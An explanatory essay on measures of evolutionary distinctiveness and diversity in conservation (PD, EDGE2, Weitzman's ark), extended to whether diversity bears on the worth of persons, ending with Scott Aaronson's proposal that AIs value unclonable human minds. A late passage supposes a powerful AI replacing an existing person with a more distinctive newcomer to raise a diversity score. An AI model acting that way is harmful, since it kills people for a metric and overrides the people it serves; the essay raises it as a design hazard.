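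This kind of predictability differs from the kinds that lower a score under curiosity rewards. The brown frog's score depends only on which of its relatives are alive, and it would rise from 1 to 10 if the green frog disappeared. The score would stay at 1 if a biologist sequenced the brown frog's genome and learned to forecast every hop. A frog that did exactly the same thing every day would score no lower than an erratic one.

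Cardillo (2023), in *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, gives two reasons for conserving many features. Varied species may help ecosystems keep working as conditions change. People may also find uses for features that nobody has yet studied, such as a compound that turns out to be a drug. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping such possibilities open. Option value explains why a measure based on ancestry appeals to conservationists, since they can't count features they don't know about.

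### What one species adds, and what a group adds

The marginal value of a species is what the set loses if only that species dies out. In the example, the marginal values are 1, 1 and 10 million years, which add up to 12 of the 21 million. The missing 9 million belong to the branch leading to both sisters. Neither sister gets credit for that branch, because it is lost only if both die out.

Judging each extinction separately can therefore be misleading. Losing the brown frog reduces diversity by 1, which may look acceptable, but losing the green frog after that reduces it by 10. *Climate Change Impacts on the Tree of Life* gives a similar example with five species. Losing one removes 5 units of PD, and later losses each remove about as much, until the last member of the group disappears and a deep branch of 20 units is lost too.

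A common way to account for shared branches is to divide each one equally among the living species descended from it. Biologists call a species' total share its evolutionary distinctiveness, or ED:

ED = Σ (length of branch) / (number of living species descended from it),

where the sum covers every branch between the species and the root. Each sister gets the whole of its own branch and half of the one they share, 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. The horned frog gets 10. The scores now add up to 21, but they no longer show how much PD would fall if a species died out. The brown frog's 5.5 is too high if the green frog survives and too low if it doesn't.

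### Why equal shares are Shapley values

Dividing a branch equally agrees with the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing what a group achieves together among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order of joining. *The Shapley Value of Phylogenetic Trees* (Haake, Kashiwada and Su, 2008) applied this method to species, with PD as the group's achievement.

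If the brown frog arrives before the green one, it adds 10 million years, which is the length of its own branch plus the branch the two share. If it arrives afterwards, it adds only its own branch, which is 1 million years. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the brown frog adds 5.5 million years on average. The horned frog adds 10 million years whenever it arrives.

The same reasoning works for any tree. A branch is added to the total when the first of its descendants arrives. If it has *n* descendants, each comes first in one *n*th of the orders, so each gets one *n*th of the branch. Coronado, Riera and Rosselló (2018), in *The Fair Proportion is a Shapley Value on phylogenetic networks too*, credit Fuchs and Jin with proving that the two scores always match on rooted trees. They extend the result to networks, where separate lineages can rejoin, for instance when two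 species interbreed.

The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two members who always add the same amount must get the same share, and a member who never adds anything must get nothing. When two achievements are added together, a member's share of the result must be the sum of the member's shares of each. Anyone who accepts these as conditions of fair division therefore has to divide branches equally.

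But those conditions are about dividing credit, while a conservationist with a limited budget wants to know which action will prevent the greatest loss. Haake and colleagues acknowledge that species are hardly the rational players game theory usually assumes. An equal share gives the brown frog the same score whether the green frog is thriving or almost extinct.

### Adding the risk of extinction

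In 2007 the Zoological Society of London began ranking species that were both Evolutionarily Distinct and Globally Endangered (EDGE). *Mammals on the EDGE* set out the original score, which combined the equal share with a species' place on the IUCN's Red List of threatened species:

EDGE = ln(1 + ED) + GE · ln 2.

GE runs from 0 for a species of least concern to 4 for a critically endangered one. Each step adds ln 2 to the score, which has the same effect as doubling 1 + ED. The formula included a species' own extinction risk but not that of its relatives.

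Gumbs, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *The EDGE2 protocol*, present a replacement that specialists agreed on after a workshop in 2017. It gives a species all of its own branch, plus each shared branch multiplied by the probability that every other species descended from it will die out. The result, called ED2, is how much PD the species is expected to add in future if it survives. If the green frog has a probability *p* of extinction, then

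ED2 for the brown frog = 1 + 9*p*.

The EDGE2 score multiplies this figure by the brown frog's own probability of extinction, which gives the amount of PD conservationists can expect to save by making the frog safe. The protocol sets the probability at 97% for critically endangered species and halves it at each step down the Red List, to about 6% for species of least concern. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that there is little agreement about these probabilities, and chose these values so that different studies could produce comparable scores.

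| State of the green frog | Brown frog's ED2 | Brown frog's EDGE2, if it is critically endangered |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to survive | 1 | 0.97 |
| Least concern | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Endangered | 5.37 | 5.20 |
| Critically endangered | 9.73 | 9.44 |
| Extinct | 10 | 9.70 |

Wicke and Mooers explain that the older score is a special case of ED2. If all species face the same unknown risk *p*, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average of 1 + 9*p* is 5.5. Equal sharing therefore gives the right expected contribution for someone who knows the tree but nothing about which species are in danger.

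Each EDGE2 score still measures the benefit of protecting one species alone. Suppose both sisters are critically endangered and score 9.44 each, while the horned frog is only vulnerable, with a 24% risk of extinction, and scores 2.43. Protecting one sister and the horned frog would save an expected 11.9 million years, compared with 10.4 million for protecting the two sisters, even though the sisters have the highest scores. Once the brown frog is safe, the green frog's score falls from 9.44 to 0.97, because it is no longer needed to preserve the branch they share. Recalculating the scores after each choice finds the best pair here, but finding the best set within a budget can be much harder when some species cost more to protect than others.

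The formula also assumes that species die out independently. If both sisters were endangered, with a 48.5% risk each, the chance of losing both would be 24%. But if both species lived only in the same pond and would die out in the same drought, that chance would be 48.5%, and the expected loss from their shared branch would double.

### What EDGE2 shows for mammals

Gumbs and colleagues applied EDGE2 to 6,253 mammal species. Because the mammal evolutionary tree and the extinction risks are both uncertain, they calculated each species' score 1,000 times, using a different plausible tree and set of risks each time, and took the median. The typical ED2 was 2 million years. The highest was 77 million, for the aardvark, and the lowest was 0.08 million, for Baker's tent-making bat. The aardvark is in little danger, so the mountain pygmy possum had the highest EDGE2 score, at 25 million years, compared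 with a typical score of 0.2 million.

The priority list contains the 645 threatened species whose scores were above the mammal median in at least 95% of the calculations. Gumbs and colleagues estimate that safeguarding the 100 highest-ranking threatened mammals, 1.6% of all mammal species, would secure 719 million years of PD, or 23% of the avertable expected loss. They calculated the percentage by adding individual scores, which counts a branch twice if two threatened relatives share it. The distortion is probably modest, because most of a typical mammal's score comes from its own branch.

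Taking relatives into account greatly changed some species' scores. Long-beaked echidnas scored lower because they share a long branch with the short-beaked echidna, which is in little danger. The Indian pangolin scored higher because its three closest relatives are all critically endangered. The red panda's score hardly changed because most of it came from the species' own branch. Madagascar gained 44 priority species, mainly lemurs, many of which are in danger along with their relatives.

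Ranking by EDGE appears to work as intended, even though it scores each species individually. Redding and Mooers (2015), in *Ranking Mammal Species for Conservation*, tested the original version and found that protecting EDGE mammals would preserve much more evolutionary history than protecting threatened species chosen at random, and more than ranking by danger alone or distinctiveness alone.

### Weitzman's ark

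The economist Martin Weitzman reached similar results by a different route. He didn't start from a tree but from the distance between each pair of species, which could come from their genes or anything else that shows how different they are. His diversity function builds up the value V of a set S from smaller sets:

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)],

where *d* is the distance from species *i* to its nearest relative among the others. A single species gets a fixed starting value.

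Suppose the distance between two of the three frogs is the time since they split, and the starting value is 10. The green and horned frogs together are worth 10 + 10 = 20. Adding the brown frog, which is 1 away from its nearest relative, brings the total to 21. Taking out the horned frog first gives the same total, since the two sisters are worth 11 together and the horned frog is 10 away from them. Losing one sister lowers the total by 1, losing both lowers it by 11, and losing the horned frog lowers it by 10, the same losses as under PD. When the distances don't fit a tree this neatly, different orders can give different totals, and the formula uses the largest.

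Weitzman separates this measure from other reasons for valuing a species. In *What to preserve*, he observes that people who say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. He considers these qualities important but thinks they have little to do with diversity, which he calls a measure of "collective dissimilarity".

He brought the two together in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (Weitzman, 1998), which asks how to preserve diversity on a limited budget. Noah has to decide which species to take aboard, and ranks them by

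R = (D + U) · ΔP / C.

Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains the terms. D is a species' distinctiveness, and U is its direct utility, or whatever else people value in it (pandas are cute, and goats are useful). ΔP is how much a project would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. The ranking is a very good approximation to the best solution.

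Suppose $5 million would raise the horned frog's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and $1 million would raise the brown frog's by 40. If the frogs are valued only for their distinctiveness, the horned frog scores 10 × 0.1 / 5 = 0.2 and the brown frog 1 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.4. The brown frog boards first, although it is only a tenth as distinctive, because each dollar raises its chance of survival 20 times as much. If visitors also enjoy its song, and Noah values that at 2, its score rises to (1 + 2) × 0.4 / 1 = 1.2.

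Weitzman's ranking reduces to EDGE2 if direct utility is zero, every project costs the same and protection always works. The gain in survival then equals the species' entire extinction risk, and D is its expected contribution to future PD. Weitzman's version is more complete, but it requires someone to convert utility, such as the value of a frog's song, into millions of years of evolution. Because he adds utility to distinctiveness instead of multiplying them, a species with a very close relative can still rank high for its utility.

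### Uses in policy

The Zoological Society of London's EDGE programme has supported more than 120 conservation projects worldwide. It was partly a response to the attention that large, popular animals receive. According to *Mammals on the EDGE*, about three quarters of conservation projects for particular mammal species were aimed at such animals, while nobody had suggested a specific measure for 42 of the 100 mammals with the highest scores.

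International bodies use these measures too. IPBES, which assesses the state of nature for governments, uses PD as an indicator of how well nature is keeping future options open. In May 2026, Félix Forest and colleagues published the first such assessment of flowering plants, *High risk of extinction across the flowering plant tree of life*. They estimate that 21.2% of the group's evolutionary history is at risk and identify 9,945 priority species, about 3% of the 335,497 they analysed. The priority species include the vanilla orchid and the giant, foul-smelling titan arum, according to Cockerill's *Scientists Studying Earth's Flowering Plants Issue a Stark Warning to Humanity* (2026). The results will feed into indicators for the Global Biodiversity Framework, which governments adopted in 2022, according to Countryside Jobs' *Nature on the edge of extinction* (2026).

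National practice has changed less. Cardillo's 2023 review of the field found little evidence that countries were using PD in their own conservation plans. He doubted that most people would care about the difference between 20 and 25 million years of evolutionary history. He thinks EDGE has done better with the public because it draws attention to particular animals and plants.

### Whether relatives really predict features

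The case for using PD as a guide to useful features depends on how well the features of a species' relatives predict its own. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, tested this on more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. They described each species by a few ecological traits, which for mammals were diet, body mass, when the animal is active and how high above the ground it feeds. They plotted the species by these traits and measured how much space a chosen set enclosed, so a set of very different animals scored high.

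They then compared sets chosen to maximise PD with random sets and the best possible sets. On average, PD closed 18% of the gap between a random choice and the best one. (They describe this in the abstract as an 18% gain over random choice, which is a different quantity.) PD did better than random choice on average in 88% of the families and regions they examined, but in 36% of the trials a set chosen for PD captured less variety than a random one.

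Phylogenetic diversity (PD) failed in two ways, because how closely species are related can be a poor guide to how similar they are. In the Sahara, the cheetah lives alongside a small desert cat that is a fairly close relative. A set of species chosen for PD tends to include only one of the two and may leave out the cheetah, which is much more unusual. In New Guinea, many bats have been evolving separately for a very long time but still have similar traits, so choosing species for PD adds many of these bats and little variety.

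Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019), in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity*, replied that Mazel and colleagues had tested the wrong thing, because Faith's argument covers all the features of a species, known and unknown, not just four ecological ones. They mention a substance in Tasmanian devil milk that fights antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which nobody would have found by recording the animal's diet and weight. They also warn that setting priorities region by region could lead to global losses, because a species might fall just short of being a priority in every region.

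In their 2019 reply to this criticism, Mazel and colleagues agreed that their traits were only one way to measure features, and said they had never called for conservationists to abandon PD. But they wanted tests rather than anecdotes such as the one about milk. Their study had also included a global analysis, which gave similar results. Cardillo sees a deeper problem with Owen and colleagues' position, because if the features that matter include all the unknown ones, PD's supporters could dismiss any unfavourable test as incomplete.

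*Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people* (Gumbs, Gray and colleagues, 2023) gets around part of this problem. Every known use of a bird was once unknown, so the researchers asked how many useful species people would have kept if they had chosen birds by phylogenetic diversity before knowing any of their uses. They tested four kinds of use, with sets of five different sizes.

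| Use | Species with that use | Tests in which PD clearly beat random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, such as ornaments | 112 | 5 of 5 |
| Food | 1,402 | 4 of 5 |
| Medicine | 57 | 3 of 5 |
| Pets and display | 3,855 | 0 of 5 |

Phylogenetic diversity (PD) did well when useful species were scattered across the evolutionary tree and badly when they were clustered. For example, nearly half of the birds kept as pets are perching birds, a single order, and a method that avoids close relatives will pass over most of them. Similar studies of plants also favour PD. Molina-Venegas (2021), in *Conserving evolutionarily distinct species is critical to safeguard human well-being*, found that closely related plants often provided few and redundant benefits, as Faith's argument predicts.

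The bird study also tested choosing threatened species for their unusual traits, which did about as well overall as choosing by PD. But the two methods picked mostly different species, with only 9% overlap between the top 5% of threatened birds on each list. Having few relatives is therefore a poor guide to whether a bird's known traits are unusual, and a conservationist who wanted to preserve many uses would do better to consider both.

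The critics have mathematical support on one point. In the frog example, PD matched the number of features exactly, but this depended on no lineage ever losing a feature. *The expected loss of feature diversity (versus phylogenetic diversity)* cites a proof that, once lineages can lose features, the match fails for all but trivial trees. If the green frog has lost three of the nine features it once shared with the brown frog, four features would disappear if the brown frog went extinct, although PD would still fall by 1.

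The tree may also be wrong. Cardillo cites a simulation in which different assumptions about the pace of evolution put the origin of the same group anywhere from 3 to 30 million years ago. In another simulation, PD estimates were off by 6% to 14% on average. He also reports that trait differences tend to grow with evolutionary distance only among fairly close relatives. The claim that the horned frog has more to lose than the brown frog is therefore more credible than the claim that a species isolated for 100 million years has ten times as much to lose as the horned frog.

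PD is therefore a reasonable bet when people know little about the features they want to keep, but it is a poor substitute for information about those features when people have it.

### What the scores rank

All these measures exist to divide limited rescue work among species. If there were enough money to protect all three frogs, nobody would need to rank them. A low EDGE2 score means that protecting a species would save little additional evolutionary history, because either the species or its relatives are already safe. The aardvark's rank doesn't make it less valuable than the mountain pygmy possum, and Gumbs and colleagues put it on a separate watch list because losing it would be so serious.

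The scores also leave out most of what people care about in a species. Weitzman acknowledges this about his own diversity function, and Owen and colleagues describe PD as representing several values, including the wonder people feel at unusual living things. None of the formulas accounts for animal suffering, so a plan that kept the last few brown frogs in cramped tanks would score as well as one that restored their pond, if the frogs were equally likely to survive.

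The formulas also don't rank individuals. PD depends on which species exist, not on how many members they have. If one of a thousand brown frogs dies, or one of a thousand horned frogs, PD stays at 21. Individuals matter only through their effect on the survival of the species, so a breeding female in a tiny population matters a great deal and a frog too old to breed hardly matters at all. Scoring individual frogs or people by their distinctiveness would require putting individuals at the tips of the tree and finding a new reason to value the length of its branches.

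## Applying distinctiveness and diversity to persons

Weitzman's diversity function requires only a distance between each pair of members, so we could apply it to people by using a questionnaire to measure those distances. Suppose Ana, her neighbour Eva and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about their habits and tastes, and the distance between two people is the number of questions they answer differently. Ana and Eva differ on 2 questions, and Ben differs from each of them on 40. The last column of the table covers the case where Eva's answers are identical to Ana's.

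| Who dies | Diversity lost if Ana and Eva differ on 2 questions | Diversity lost if they differ on none |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 |
| Eva | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 |
| Ana and Eva | 42 | 40 |

Like the brown and green frogs, Ana and Eva each look dispensable, but losing both would reduce diversity at least as much as losing Ben. If Eva were identical to Ana, Ana's death would raise Eva's score from 0 to 40, although Eva herself hadn't changed. Equal sharing, the method behind evolutionary distinctiveness, would give two duplicates 20 points each, but a thousand duplicates only 0.04 each.

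The scores also depend on the questions. Suppose the questionnaire asks about upbringing instead, and Ana and Ben are siblings who differ on 10 answers, while Eva grew up abroad and differs from each of them on 44. Eva's death would then mean a loss of 44 points, and Ana's or Ben's a loss of only 10. With enough questions about particular memories and friendships, nobody would have a near-duplicate. Biologists can at least defend time since a common ancestor as a rough guide to shared features, but no comparable standard exists for people.

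### Whether variety is good for its own sake

These numbers matter morally only if variety among people is worth having. Variety is useful, since a town needs both nurses and plumbers, but some philosophers think it is also good in itself. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel asks what we would hope for on a planet we will never see or affect. He expects most readers to hope for many ways of life and many opinions, and admits he has no argument to persuade anyone who doesn't.

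Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, use three thought experiments to test how far this intuition goes. In the first, the universe is about to end, and humanity can save three objects in a capsule that nobody will ever open. Baum and Owe would send a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups. That choice might only reflect affection for human civilisation, so in the second experiment they replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, invented things known only to differ from one another. They would still send one of each. In the third, the capsule holds three people, and they would choose a more varied group over a less varied one, as long as everyone's life in the capsule would go equally well in both cases.

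The second thought experiment is a box that maximises the diversity of whatever goes into it and changes nothing else. Baum and Owe lean towards using it, though they are also somewhat drawn to a moderate level of diversity. But in a large collection of, say, 100 items, they would want perhaps 80 to 90 types rather than 100 unique items, so that some types had more members than others and the overall pattern was more varied. On that view, a good mixture of people would include some who resemble each other.

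The third is a genie that can rearrange all the matter in the universe into whatever pattern is morally best. If wellbeing were all that mattered, the genie might repeat one very happy arrangement of atoms everywhere. Baum and Owe disagree about how much wellbeing to give up for variety. One would give up none and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little. They conclude that diversity is probably weak compared with other values.

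Sober argued that diversity can't explain why some environmentalists worry so much about any extinction, because a world with many species loses little diversity when one disappears. Baum and Owe reply that this shows only that diversity isn't the sole value. But Sober's argument is even stronger for people. One death among eight billion people hardly changes humanity's diversity but is still a terrible loss, so the loss of diversity can't be the main reason a death is bad.

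Bouville pointed out that men greatly outnumber women in prison, so making prisons more diverse would mean locking up more women. He and Sarkar noted that a healthy, wealthy population becomes more diverse if some of its members fall ill or become poor. Baum and Owe accept that other values can outweigh diversity. They add that people who value diversity usually care about different kinds of things rather than different amounts of one thing, and that on some definitions unequal amounts reduce diversity. To test whether unequal wealth is bad in itself, they imagine a rich family and a poor family who are equally happy, and don't find this obviously worse than two rich families. That is a fair answer for the imagined families, but in practice poverty usually makes people unhappy, so anyone who values diversity needs to value wellbeing much more.

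### Varied experiences

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, argues that only the experiences of conscious beings matter morally, and that a world is better, other things equal, if those experiences are more varied. He therefore gives no weight to a varied collection of cups and balls.

Livermore's main example is a society that sends ships to other stars, each carrying frozen embryos that will grow into a colony of about a million people. Under the Unique Plan, every ship has its own founding population. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits each of a million embryos into identical twins, so that every ship carries the same population. This is so much easier that the society can launch far more ships. To remove the practical reasons for preferring the Unique Plan, Livermore stipulates that the extra ships more than make up for the risk that one problem will ruin every identical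 colony, and that the colonists don't mind having copies elsewhere. The Identical Plan therefore produces more total wellbeing. He argues that anyone who still sees something to regret in it values diversity separately from wellbeing.

He calls the resulting view heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". It adds the diversity of experiences to two familiar values, the amount of wellbeing and how fairly people share it. He leaves open how much weight each should get. The view gives some reason to save species, languages and cultures, and to create new kinds of mind, including artificial ones if they could be conscious. That could put humanity as a whole at a disadvantage, since new minds might differ from existing ones far more than another human would.

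Livermore also counts variety only among good experiences. If every unusual experience added value, a person suffering in some novel way might be better for the world than the same person living a good but common life. He treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare, so if Ana and a million others have the same illness, her pain still counts in full.

### Whether a copy adds as much as the original

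Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. If they share one, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, and torturing someone does no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already exists somewhere. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible brain state already exists somewhere. If identical brains shared one experience, nobody could then ever cause any pain or pleasure. He considers this absurd and concludes that there are two experiences. So if Eva were an exact copy of Ana and both broke a leg in the same way, there would be two pains.

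That settles how many experiences there are, but the second could still add less value to the world than the first. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory additive if it treats the value of a world as the sum of what each member contributes. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, defends a non-additive theory, on which extra people add more value when the population is small. According to Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Hurka starts from the fact that people go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because there are so few, and suggests that the value of human lives may depend on their number in a similar way.

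Hurka's theory has an awkward consequence. Adding someone with a happy life can make the world worse if that life is below average. Whether it would be right to create a happy hermit whom nobody will ever meet could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Sider shows that a theory of this general type can avoid the problem. For people whose lives are worth living, his formula ranks them from best off to worst off and adds up their wellbeing *u* with shrinking weights:

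value = u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …,

where *r* is slightly more than 1. Adding a person whose life is worth living then always raises the total.

Suppose *r* is 1.1 and Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a wellbeing of 10. Together they are worth 10 + 9.1 + 8.3, or about 27.4, and no number of people at that level could be worth more than 110. The order of people who are equally well off is arbitrary, so the total would fall by the same 8.3 whichever of the three died. An extra person can therefore add less to a crowded world without anyone counting for less than the others. Sider doesn't recommend the formula, partly on grounds of fairness. It gives the greatest weight to whoever is best off, so transferring wellbeing from the worst off to the best off raises the total.

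Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, makes the reduction in an added life's value depend on its similarity to other lives, not just on how many there are. Each kind of good experience can add only a limited amount of value to the world, and each new instance brings the total closer to that limit. The draft illustrates this with the formula x/(x + 1), where *x* is the wellbeing in one region of possible experiences. If each life had a wellbeing of 1 and affected only one region, the first life would add 0.5, a second, identical life would add about 0.17, and a life of a new kind would add 0.5.

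The version MacAskill prefers has a much smaller effect at ordinary scales. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, he says a second identical life would add almost as much value as the first. In the draft, he suggests reaching half the limit might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. If the formula were scaled to fit that figure and all eight billion people alive were near-copies of Ana, her life would add slightly less value than a unique one, a difference of under two parts in 10²⁶. The effect would be noticeable only if a civilisation could copy minds in astronomical numbers.

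Suffering is harder for this view to handle. If the same formula applies to suffering, then adding it to a world that already contains an enormous amount of the same kind makes that world hardly any worse. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his theory. Livermore's rule about suffering avoids this result, but only by treating good and bad experiences differently.

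### Measuring how different two lives are

Livermore proposes to measure the diversity of lives with Weitzman's method. He suggests describing each life as a distribution over possible experiences and measuring the distance between two lives by a symmetrical version of their Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula behind information gain. If we add the divergence in each direction and count only how often people use each door, Ana is 4.75 bits away from both Ben and Cleo. Ben and Cleo are zero bits apart, because both use all four doors equally often. Ana, the most regular of the three, is also the most distinctive, because losing her would reduce diversity by 4.75 bits, whereas losing Ben or Cleo would not reduce it while the other remained.

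If the measure included the order in which people use the doors, it would separate Ben from Cleo, but the divergence between them would be infinite because Ben sometimes takes the same door two days running and Cleo never does. The divergence is infinite whenever one person has an experience that the other never has. This is true of almost any two real people, so the measure would need a distance with an upper limit.

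Another of Livermore's examples shows the difference between a varied life and a distinctive one. Three people live through three periods, and each person has an experience of type X, Y or Z in each period.

| | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Left World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |

Each experience occurs three times in each world, so the two worlds are equally diverse if we count separate experiences. Livermore thinks whole lives are the more natural unit. Counting whole lives makes Left World more diverse, although Betty and Caleb have less variety in their own lives there.

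If the distance between two people is the share of their time that they spend differently, then in Left World Abe is 1/3 away from each of the others, who are 2/3 apart. The procedure Livermore describes starts with one person, repeatedly adds whoever is nearest to those already included, and sums the distances. For Left World the total is 2/3 with or without Abe. Weitzman's own function credits Abe with 1/3 and the other two with 2/3 each. Abe has the most varied life of the three but adds the least diversity, because his life lies between the other two. These measures therefore give low scores to people who are typical, whether or not their days are repetitive.

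### Making people worse off for the sake of variety

Anyone who values variety must accept that a change can make the world worse even though it harms nobody. MacAskill shows this with two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and no two people are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. If everyone in Variety were raised to that person's level of wellbeing while remaining different from each other, some people would gain and nobody would lose, so this looks like an improvement. The improved world has the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so if wellbeing is all that counts, the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

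To avoid that conclusion, MacAskill limits both steps to comparisons between worlds with the same kinds of lives. The first step relies on the Pareto principle, that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Livermore also gives up this principle except where diversity stays the same. Suppose Ana would be slightly happier if she took up Eva's favourite hobby, and nobody would be worse off. On Livermore's view, the world could be worse if she did, because her life would be more like Eva's. He compares this with a familiar objection to egalitarianism, that it can count a change as an improvement in one respect when it only makes the better-off worse off.

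In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill discusses Elliott Thornley's version of this objection, which is that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that most of us would rather live a varied life than repeat our single best moment forever, even though some of our moments would then be less good. But someone who makes that choice gets the varied life, whereas Ana might get nothing if she gave up her hobby so that humanity would be more varied. The comparison works only for people who think, as some utilitarians do, that the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance.

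A similar problem arises for cultures. Baum and Owe discuss Levy's thought experiment about a machine that painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. The members might be better off, but the disappearance of their culture would still seem a loss. One can regret that loss and still think the choice is theirs to make.

### Why a varied population can have equal members

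If variety makes a population better, the population loses less of that value when a typical person dies. It doesn't follow that the typical person has a weaker claim to help. An orchestra with thirty violins is better for also having a harp, and a manager with one vacancy might reasonably pass over another violinist. But if the concert hall catches fire, the firefighters have no reason to rescue the harpist first. A violinist loses as much by dying as the harpist does, even if the orchestra could quickly replace the violinist.

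The questionnaire scores measure the first kind of loss. Eva's death would raise Ana's score without giving Ana any more to lose, so Ana's claim to an ambulance can't depend on whether Eva recovered from pneumonia.

Rarity often makes an animal valuable for a similar reason. In *Rarity and endangerment*, Simon James argues that members of a valuable species typically have value as a means to preserving it, and that this value tends to rise steeply as their numbers fall. He also thinks a conscious animal that is the last of its kind can be more valuable in another way, because its way of experiencing the world largely disappears when it dies. That might give extra importance to the last speaker of a language, but it doesn't make anyone else's death less bad for them.

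Some people think that only the value of the outcome matters in a rescue. On their view, it does follow from the value of a varied population that a typical person is less important. Giving diversity a low weight wouldn't prevent this, because even a very small weight decides a tie. Livermore tests his own view with a tie in which a scarce medicine can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Diversity favours the small group. It would decide the case even if it served only as a tiebreaker, as one of the genie example's authors prefers, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

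Livermore tries to reconcile this with treating people equally. People who didn't know what their place in society would be might want insurance against being poor or ill, but he sees no reason for them to want insurance against having unusual experiences, since people with unusual experiences may be rich and powerful. He suggests that equal respect may be important enough to exclude diversity from the decision, in which case a lottery would be a fairer way to break the tie. If humanity instead chose one passenger of each type for the capsule, and Ana were one of a million people of her type while Ben was the only one of his, Ben would be certain of a seat and Ana would have a one in a million chance.

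Choosing who will come into existence is different, because someone who never exists can't complain about being passed over. Livermore's two colony plans are choices of this kind, so a person could prefer the Unique Plan and still insist on treating all existing people equally. His example of a scarce fertility treatment is less clear-cut. He thinks diversity might reasonably favour would-be parents from the small group, since this could have a large effect on who is born and only a mild effect on existing people. But a couple from the large group, who would lose their chance of a child because many people are like them, might not consider the effect mild.

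A powerful AI that can add new people could also use them to replace existing ones. If it replaced Eva with a newcomer who differed from both Ana and Ben on 40 questions, it would lose 2 points of diversity and gain 40, even if the newcomer's life were no better than Eva's. This counts as an improvement because the score depends only on the populations before and after. To protect Eva, a designer would have to exclude diversity from decisions about whether existing people live or die, even if it had little weight in other decisions.

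## Whether being predictable lowers a person's moral worth

Some people think each human is special because nobody can fully predict or copy them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed teaching AI systems to value people for roughly this reason in a 2024 talk, while working on AI safety at OpenAI. His proposal raises the question of what would happen to people whom a machine could predict or copy.

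### Minds that get only one chance

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson describes making poems and pictures with AI. However good they were, he never wanted to hang one on the wall, because he could get a thousand equally good ones by refreshing the page. He thinks an AI never really commits to anything, since its users can always rewind it and try again, while a human artist has time for only a few works and has to choose. Similarly, he argues that it is unclear what murdering an AI would mean if many servers held copies of it, whereas a person's death is final.

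Future technology might copy people too. Aaronson's reply uses the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The proof takes a few lines. A quantum bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that if you feed in a combination, you get the same combination of the outputs:

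a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.

But two true copies of the original bit would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

The two results match only if a or b is zero, so the machine works only on bits that were definitely 0 or definitely 1. Measuring the bit first doesn't help, because a measurement generally reveals too little to make a copy and destroys the original combination.

According to Aaronson, whether the no-cloning theorem matters for people depends on how brains work. If Ana's identity depends only on which neurons fire and how they connect, a scanner could in principle record it, and the theorem would be irrelevant. If it also depends on molecular detail, nobody could copy her exactly. Quantum teleportation could still move her to Mars, but only by destroying the original.

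In the second case, no machine could make well-calibrated forecasts of her choices far enough ahead without taking measurements that changed who she was. (Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes the same obstacle in Aaronson's "Prediction Game", in which a computer tries to predict a person's decisions. The computer needs a faithful brain scan to set up its model, and quantum mechanics may rule out such a scan.

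Aaronson distinguishes this from randomness. Ben's doors are random, but an observer can learn the exact odds, and Aaronson agrees that this kind of chance doesn't contribute to free will. He means "Knightian uncertainty", where the observer can't even give the odds. He suggests it could come from particles that have been in unknown quantum states since shortly after the Big Bang. Some reach our brains, where they might make a neuron fire and eventually change a decision.

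He would therefore have developers teach AIs a "new religion". Its first commandment would be to look for intelligent, creative minds that nobody can cleanly copy or back up. AIs should not destroy or enslave these minds, or digitize them against their will. They should give them as much autonomy as possible and defer to their wishes, because such minds "only get one chance".

Aaronson acknowledges that this idea is no defence against an AI that doesn't care about human specialness, and he isn't sure it would help with alignment. He expects critics to say that a limit on prediction has nothing to do with free will. He also admits that nobody can prove the unknown quantum states have anything to do with sentience, though he says nobody can rule it out.

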